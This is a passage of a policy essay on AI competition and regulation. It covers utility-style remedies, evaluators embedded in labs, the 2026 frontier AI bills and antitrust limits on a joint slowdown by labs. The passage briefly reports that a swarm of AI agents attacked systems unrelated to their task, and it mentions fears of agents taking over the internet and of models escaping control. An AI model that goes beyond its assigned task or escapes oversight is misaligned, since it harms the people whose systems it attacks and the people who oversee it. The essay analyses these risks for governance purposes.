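The result is sensitive to the assumptions. With $k = 0.25$, the same requirement raises total welfare from 145.4 to 154.2. Xu and colleagues also find that the trap can disappear if customers can carry their experience over to another model. A government that requires openness should therefore also make it easier for customers to move their tests and settings to a competitor.

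Other results from Xu and colleagues complicate the case for separation and public funding. A merger between the developer and its customer removes the fee between them but commits the application to one model. The merger raises welfare when learning is strong and can lower it when learning is weak, so a blanket ban on owning both layers would sometimes hurt users. A small subsidy for using AI can benefit everyone, but it can also lead the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy.

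The model includes only one customer and assumes that the developers' AI models are about equally capable, so it can't show whether regulation would slow research.

### The case for waiting

Goldstein and Salib object to treating models as a utility mainly because they think it would slow research. Under that system, the government lets one company dominate and then sets its prices and quality, or asks companies to bid for the job. Officials would have to decide which improvements to pay for in a field where leading experts disagree about what will work.

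Goldstein and Salib also argue that unusually high profits can be useful. Suppose a $1 billion research project would give a lab a six-month lead over its competitors. The project pays for itself only if the lead earns the lab more than about $167 million a month. If a regulator limited the extra profit to $100 million a month, the lab wouldn't start the project. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's idea that innovation is greatest when competition is moderate, and think today's market may be close to that level of competition.

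This is a strong argument against regulating the rates for models, but it hardly applies to equal-access rules. A lab forbidden to slow down its rivals' requests can still charge everyone a high price for a new model.

Goldstein and Salib also object that the proposals conflict, because regulating rates is a way to manage a monopoly, while a public option or funding for new companies is meant to end one. The proposals do conflict within a single market, but a government could regulate access to cloud computing, which their analysis leaves out, to preserve competition among models.

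Narechania and Sitaraman want action now. They argue that AI companies are already doing harm and that a fully established monopolist would fight regulation harder. Falling prices weaken the claim of present harm, at least for models. The argument about resistance to regulation is stronger, given how much AI companies and their investors already spend on politics. Goldstein and Salib's advice to do nothing "at least for now" doesn't address that risk.

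Another danger is that regulation can outlast the monopoly it was meant for. Trucks were taking business from the railroads by the 1920s. In 1935 Congress put trucking under the railroads' regulator, which then protected established truckers from new competitors until 1980. Congress could pass a law now whose duties take effect only when a regulator finds specified evidence, and expire after a few years unless renewed. Besanson and Celani's conditions would be a reasonable starting point for that evidence.

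### Wider ownership

Narechania and Sitaraman also support cooperative governance, in which a company's profits go to its users instead of its shareholders. Goldstein and Salib answer that frontier labs are putting everything they earn into research, so there is nothing to distribute yet. They would rather spread the gains through taxes.

How much people would gain from sharing AI companies' profits depends on how competitive the industry becomes. In one scenario for 2045, if competition holds margins to 1 percent, four AI companies make $400 billion between them, or about $43 for each of the roughly 9.4 billion people then alive. With monopoly margins of 30 percent, they make $12 trillion, or nearly $1,300 per person.

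Shared voting rights might limit how a lab uses its power. McNish includes shared governance among the old remedies for natural monopoly. In 1912, the Supreme Court ordered the owners of St. Louis's railway terminals to let other railroads join them on equal terms. If a lab's customers owned it together, they would have good reason to stop it favouring its own applications. But they would know only what executives told them about its unreleased models. Formal authority also has limits. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned as chief executive within days.

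### Evaluators inside the labs

Outsiders working inside a lab can examine a model that has no customers and so no market share. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees' and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks (*An update on independent evaluators*). In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

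These arrangements are voluntary, so a lab can narrow them. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce rely on "whatever access they can negotiate". A lab can also cut material from evaluators' reports, as Anthropic did with METR's report on AI-assisted research. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argues that the law should require independent monitors at every company.

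To limit the power of a lab's leaders, evaluators would need to look at more than safety tests. They could check who may use versions of the lab's models without the usual restrictions, whether the lab keeps complete records of that use, and how much computing capacity it spends on its own projects. They could also report how far the lab's best internal model is ahead of the best one it sells. A lab could require two people to approve any unrestricted use, making it harder for one executive to misuse the models secretly. These rules would be inexpensive, but they would fail if a lab could hide anything it wanted by labeling it research.

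### The 2026 bills

Congress is considering three major proposals for frontier AI, none of which had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the news site Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Stage | Main checks on developers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Licensed private verifiers and emergency orders |
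| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff on 3 December | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline published on 19 November | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would include civil penalties and emergency power over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Transformer reports that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

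The FRONTIER Act shows how far such a law could reach inside a lab. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. Larger developers would have to publish a safety framework that also governs internal use, and report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Developers that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time.

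These duties would apply to a secret model, but only for catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people, or cause $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons, certain crimes that an AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Using a secret model to take over industries or run a lobbying campaign would fall outside the definition.

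Under the revenue test, a lab that spent $20 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing would also escape the verifier, unless an affiliated company had enough revenue. Yet that lab would be keeping all of its AI for itself. A test based only on spending or computing capacity would cover it.

The fines may also be too small. The usual maximum is $1 million per violation per day, which is less than 1 percent of daily revenue for a developer that makes $50 billion a year, although several violations would add up.

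### Who does the checking

King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensed verifiers because Congress wouldn't have to write technical standards that soon go out of date. But under the FRONTIER Act each developer would choose and pay its own verifier, which would give the verifier a reason to be lenient. To address this, the bill would have Congress's auditors report each year on how independent the verifiers are.

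Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the assessments first, because no private market for independent assurance exists yet. This seems sensible while there are so few frontier labs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five and suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent. It also warns that the effectiveness of a requirement to test models before release depends on the agency doing the tests. An agency that can't hire enough experts will either delay safe models or approve dangerous ones.

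### Government power and protected incumbents

The power to block a model could itself be used to control AI. A president who wanted a lab to drop its restrictions on military use, as the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to do, could threaten to block its next release. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an earlier Senate bill left open even nationalization as a way to manage superintelligence. Nationalization would take control of the technology away from a few executives, but it could give one government an AI workforce with no private competitor.

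The July version of the FRONTIER Act has some protections against misuse of emergency orders. A preliminary order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Commerce Secretary made a new finding of danger. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could challenge it in court. But the two orders together could stop a lab's work for 135 days, long enough for a follower six months behind to close about three-quarters of the gap. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so this power would do little to restrain the government's own use of AI. Requiring a judge's approval before an order takes effect, except in a real emergency, would make political misuse harder.

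State laws could be another check on federal officials. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on several of the same subjects. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft from Senate negotiators would also override state AI laws. According to Transformer, none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

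Regulation can also protect the leading labs from competition. A $20 million approval process would be trivial for OpenAI but could stop a start-up with a $5 million model. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this by putting its heaviest duties on the biggest spenders.

Delay is harder to deal with. Suppose a developer must wait three months for approval to release each new model but may use it internally in the meantime. The developer can spend those months using the model to build the next one, while customers and smaller competitors have only the old version. Unless approval is also required for large-scale internal use, a rule meant to control the most powerful models could give their developers a longer private lead.

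## When AI labs agree to slow down

Since September 2026, the heads of several frontier labs have called for limits on their labs' pace, including how soon a lab may use a new model to build the next one. Such limits can bring antitrust law and AI safety into conflict. Antitrust law makes rivals compete, partly over who can offer a better product sooner, while someone who fears an accident with a powerful model may want those rivals to agree to wait.

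### Why a lab won't wait alone

Suppose two labs are deciding whether to spend three more months testing a new model. A lab's profit depends on what the other lab does too:

| | The other lab waits | The other lab releases now |
|---|---|---|
| This lab waits | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| This lab releases now | $13 billion | $9 billion |

The figures are invented, based on the assumption that untested models fail often enough to drive away some customers, so both labs do better if both wait. But each lab earns $3 billion more by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both release. The table leaves out the losses of a serious accident's victims, most of whom might never have bought anything from either lab.

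A lab with a two-year lead would lose little by waiting, but when four labs are almost level, each has to persuade the other three to wait too. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 model of an AI race, adding teams can raise the chance of a disaster (cited in Felstead's 2025 paper *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). In this respect a monopoly would be safer. But it would also create the danger Davidson and colleagues describe, that nobody outside the leading lab could check its models.

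An agreement to slow down can also be an ordinary cartel. Suppose four labs each spend $10 billion a year on research, mostly to avoid falling behind one another. If all four agree to halve that spending, none loses customers to the others and each saves $5 billion a year, but their customers wait longer for better models. The labs could profit even if they sincerely wanted the time for safety work.

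### How section 1 treats a joint delay

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so a lab that decides on its own to delay a model faces little risk under it. If rivals agree to delay, a court may treat the agreement as illegal per se, like price-fixing, or judge it under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harmed competition. The defendants can answer that it also helped competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit.

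Courts normally apply the per se rule to agreements that limit output. A joint pause looks like such an agreement because rivals promise not to develop or sell something, as *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) explains. A court might still choose the rule of reason for an arrangement it had never seen before. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied that rule to college football's limits on television broadcasts because teams can't run a league without agreeing on some rules, though the colleges still lost. AI labs would have a harder time arguing for the rule of reason because they already sell models without any joint rules.

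Safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers couldn't ask a court to decide that it was bad for their industry. A lab that defended a pause by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous would be making almost the same argument.

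The labs could try to present safety as product quality. If a joint testing programme made businesses trust AI and buy more of it, the programme would help competition in a way judges recognize. The argument works reasonably well for risks to customers, such as a model leaking their files, but badly for the catastrophic risks that are the main reason for a pause, because those fall largely on people who aren't customers. Felstead suggests that courts might be more lenient for this reason, but it is hard to see how they could be without balancing competition against other goods, which *Professional Engineers* seems to forbid.

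Judges also have reason to distrust rivals who agree to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing to delay smog-control equipment, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. In both cases, the authorities objected to agreements to slow work that would have protected the public.

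The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023 that when a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would pause similar models until the developer had made it safe. Felstead compares four versions:

| Version | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the labs have no agreement |
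| The labs sign a contract to pause together | High, with a real chance of automatic illegality |
| Each lab signs separately with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | In between, because one lab's failed test still stops the others |
| A law requires the pause | None for labs that comply |

The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notices to competitors and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that the labs agreed to restrict output.

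OpenAI's charter shows how easily a unilateral promise can lead to an agreement. In it, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but Felstead (2026) observes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the other project would presumably have to consent to the assistance, and the two would then have an agreement.

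### Amodei's essay and the lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

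Amodei proposed three steps. Each lab would let outside evaluators work inside it, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between labs was legally difficult, and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations.

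Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposals the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports their claim that the companies illegally restrained competition through a public agreement. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also considers AI extremely dangerous, but doesn't want private deals between for-profit companies to control its safety (Fortune).

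The subscribers first have to show that the public statements amounted to an agreement. *Interstate Circuit* (1939) is a useful precedent for them. A cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients and asked each to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas. The distributors mostly did so, and the Supreme Court held that accepting such an invitation could make them part of a conspiracy, even if they never met.

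The subscribers could find help in Altman's reply that OpenAI did "not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" to begin. They could also quote Amodei's essay, where he says coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But the distributors in 1939 had actually imposed the restrictions, whereas endorsing an essay doesn't delay a model. Each company can also say it was supporting government rules or describing its own plans. The subscribers would have a much stronger case if they found messages in which the labs agreed on how long to wait.

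News outlets had not reported a ruling on the claims by early December 2026. Even a doubtful case gives the labs' lawyers a reason for caution. If a slowdown reduced the value of 20 million subscriptions by $1 a month each, the loss would be $240 million a year, which antitrust law would triple to $720 million. A court could order one lab to pay the whole sum, and that lab would have no right under federal antitrust law to make the others pay a share.

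### The exemption and the White House accord

Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver, but the exemption AI companies sought was broad, according to Law360. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. President Trump had already rejected the September calls for regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy".

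On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Each company can tighten its own controls without an exemption. But if the companies agreed with one another to delay models, the president's signature wouldn't protect them. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about their programme and encouraged it. The Supreme Court held that officials couldn't grant immunity by tacitly approving the programme, because Congress had allowed immunity only through a formal process, which the companies hadn't used.

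### The November proposals and the charge of capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turns from agreements between labs to legislation. He proposes laws requiring risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the labs, along with powers to slow frontier development and a "speed limit" on AI that builds better AI. Under that limit, a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

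The change largely removes the problem with section 1, because labs that obey a law haven't conspired with each other. A lab can also adopt the limit alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, notes that Anthropic already uses a 14-day version. That is a modest wait compared with 60 to 90 days, but a lab that waits alone risks losing its lead.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece on Amodei's earlier proposals, compares them to an approval process that brand-name drug companies design and makers of generic drugs can't afford. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted such accusations. Karpf (2026), in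 *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Karpf doesn't think the head of the leading company should set the pace.

Anthropic's stake in the result is a good reason to examine each rule, but it doesn't show that any particular rule is bad. The speed limit would mainly hold back the leaders. If a lab normally takes 120 days to build each generation of models, adding a wait of 60 to 90 days would cut its pace by about 33 to 43 percent. A follower whose models were too weak for the rule to apply would gain on that lab.

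A government with the power to block releases would have reason to hold open-weight developers to a higher standard, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. The government could still withdraw a faulty model that runs only on its developer's machines. Open-weight developers are also the fast followers that keep prices down, so the charge of regulatory capture is strongest against this power, even if the safety concern is real.

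### Safe harbours, guidance and supervised talks

Felstead wants to protect some joint safety work without giving labs a general exemption. One way is to expand the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research ventures. Courts judge these under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government pay only actual damages if they lose. In the example above, that would cut damages from $720 million to $240 million. But the act excludes agreements that restrict what a participant sells, so it probably wouldn't cover a pause. Felstead wants Congress to add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.

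Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted companies from antitrust law when they shared information about cyber threats. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bipartisan bill in July 2026 with a similarly narrow exemption for labs that share threat information. As described, the bill would let labs warn each other about a dangerous capability but not agree to hold models back.

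Much would depend on how such a bill defined a threat. A 2025 draft from the Law Reform Institute would have protected exchanges of "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk". A lab might argue that this wording covers telling a competitor when it plans to release a risky model. The 2015 act avoids this problem by excluding information about future competitive plans, and an AI law could easily do the same.

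The agencies could also act without Congress. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on how competitors may work together. These had treated joint research as safe from antitrust challenge if at least three other independent efforts could replace it, a condition that four cooperating frontier labs would struggle to meet. Ferguson, who later became FTC chair, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into new guidance, and the Mercatus Center has urged them to cover safety testing and standards. The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Assefi, said in April 2026 that his team was open to "creative solutions" but had to protect its core mission (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*).

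Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance. One warned that industries had often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another cited *Professional Engineers* as a reason agencies shouldn't weigh lost competition against safety at all. Guidance would be useful for testing and information sharing, which are probably legal already. It would do much less for a joint pause, since subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue, and judges wouldn't have to follow the guidance.

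In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao of the Open Markets Institute call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They propose another way to structure safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Competitors in other industries already hold technical talks with lawyers present, a fixed agenda and an outside body that passes on only the data each company needs. Such precautions could make it fairly safe for labs to discuss test results, so Hanley and Rao are probably right that labs don't need a broad exemption to talk. But the precautions wouldn't protect an agreement to stop selling from antitrust law.

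An existing law offers something close to the waiver Amodei asked for. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors to deal with a threat to national defence or preparedness, and companies that follow it gain a defence against antitrust suits. Officials supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. An administration that calls the labs' request an attempt to keep out competitors is unlikely to use it for them, but a later one could.

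### Whether a pause would hold

In *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) doubts that the labs could form a lasting cartel, because technology executives are too competitive and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta does not want to join one. Secrecy also makes cheating easier, because a lab can train a model for months before anyone outside notices, whereas everyone can see a price cut.

Suppose a lab that has committed to slow down can gain an advantage worth $500 million a month by working in secret, and that getting caught costs it $2 billion. Cheating pays if the lab can hide the work for more than four months. Evaluators with employee-like access might find it within weeks, which is why Amodei treats them as the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. But if the labs had agreed to the slowdown among themselves, those evaluators would be enforcing a cartel. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires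 more than industry self-regulation* opposes leaving the labs to police themselves.

### One dangerous test result

Suppose four labs are equally advanced and a smaller developer is six months behind. One of the four discovers that its unreleased model can break into hospital networks without help, and suspects that the others' next models can too. That lab has four ways to involve the others.

| Response | Under US antitrust law now | What could make it illegal |
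|---|---|---|
| Share the test results | Probably legal | Adding prices, release dates or product plans |
| Agree on a common safety standard | Usually legal, judged case by case | Rigging the standard or boycotting those who don't adopt it |
| Agree to pause together | Probably illegal, perhaps automatically | The agreement itself |
| Ask the government to order a pause | Legal for labs that obey the order | A private agreement that goes beyond the order |

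OpenAI and Anthropic set a precedent for sharing results in 2025, when they ran their safety tests on each other's public models. If the four labs also gave their results to the smaller developer, it could fix the flaw without having to find it first. Otherwise it would have to pay for tests that its larger competitors got from each other. The labs should be careful about what else they reveal, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know more about each other's progress take greater risks.

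A common standard can keep newcomers out. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited new members to a fire-safety association to outvote a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court upheld antitrust liability in *Allied Tube* (1988). Four labs could similarly exclude smaller rivals by agreeing on a testing standard that only companies their size could afford to meet. Using an open standards body in which small developers and customers can vote would reduce this danger, as would lighter tests for weaker models.

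If the four labs privately agreed to pause for nine months, the smaller developer would have a comparable model after six months and could sell it for three months while the others held theirs back. This would help the developer enter the market but defeat the purpose of the pause. The labs might invite the developer to join the pause, or ask the cloud companies that have invested in them to stop serving it. The second option would be a group boycott, which could be illegal in its own right.

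The effect of a government-ordered pause on the smaller developer would depend on what the order covered. If it barred anyone from exceeding a certain level of capability, the smaller developer could catch up in six months, and five evenly matched competitors would resume after nine months. If it stopped all training, the smaller developer would still be six months behind when the pause ended. An American order wouldn't bind China's open-weight developers, so they could use a long pause to catch up with or overtake the American labs unless China ordered one too.
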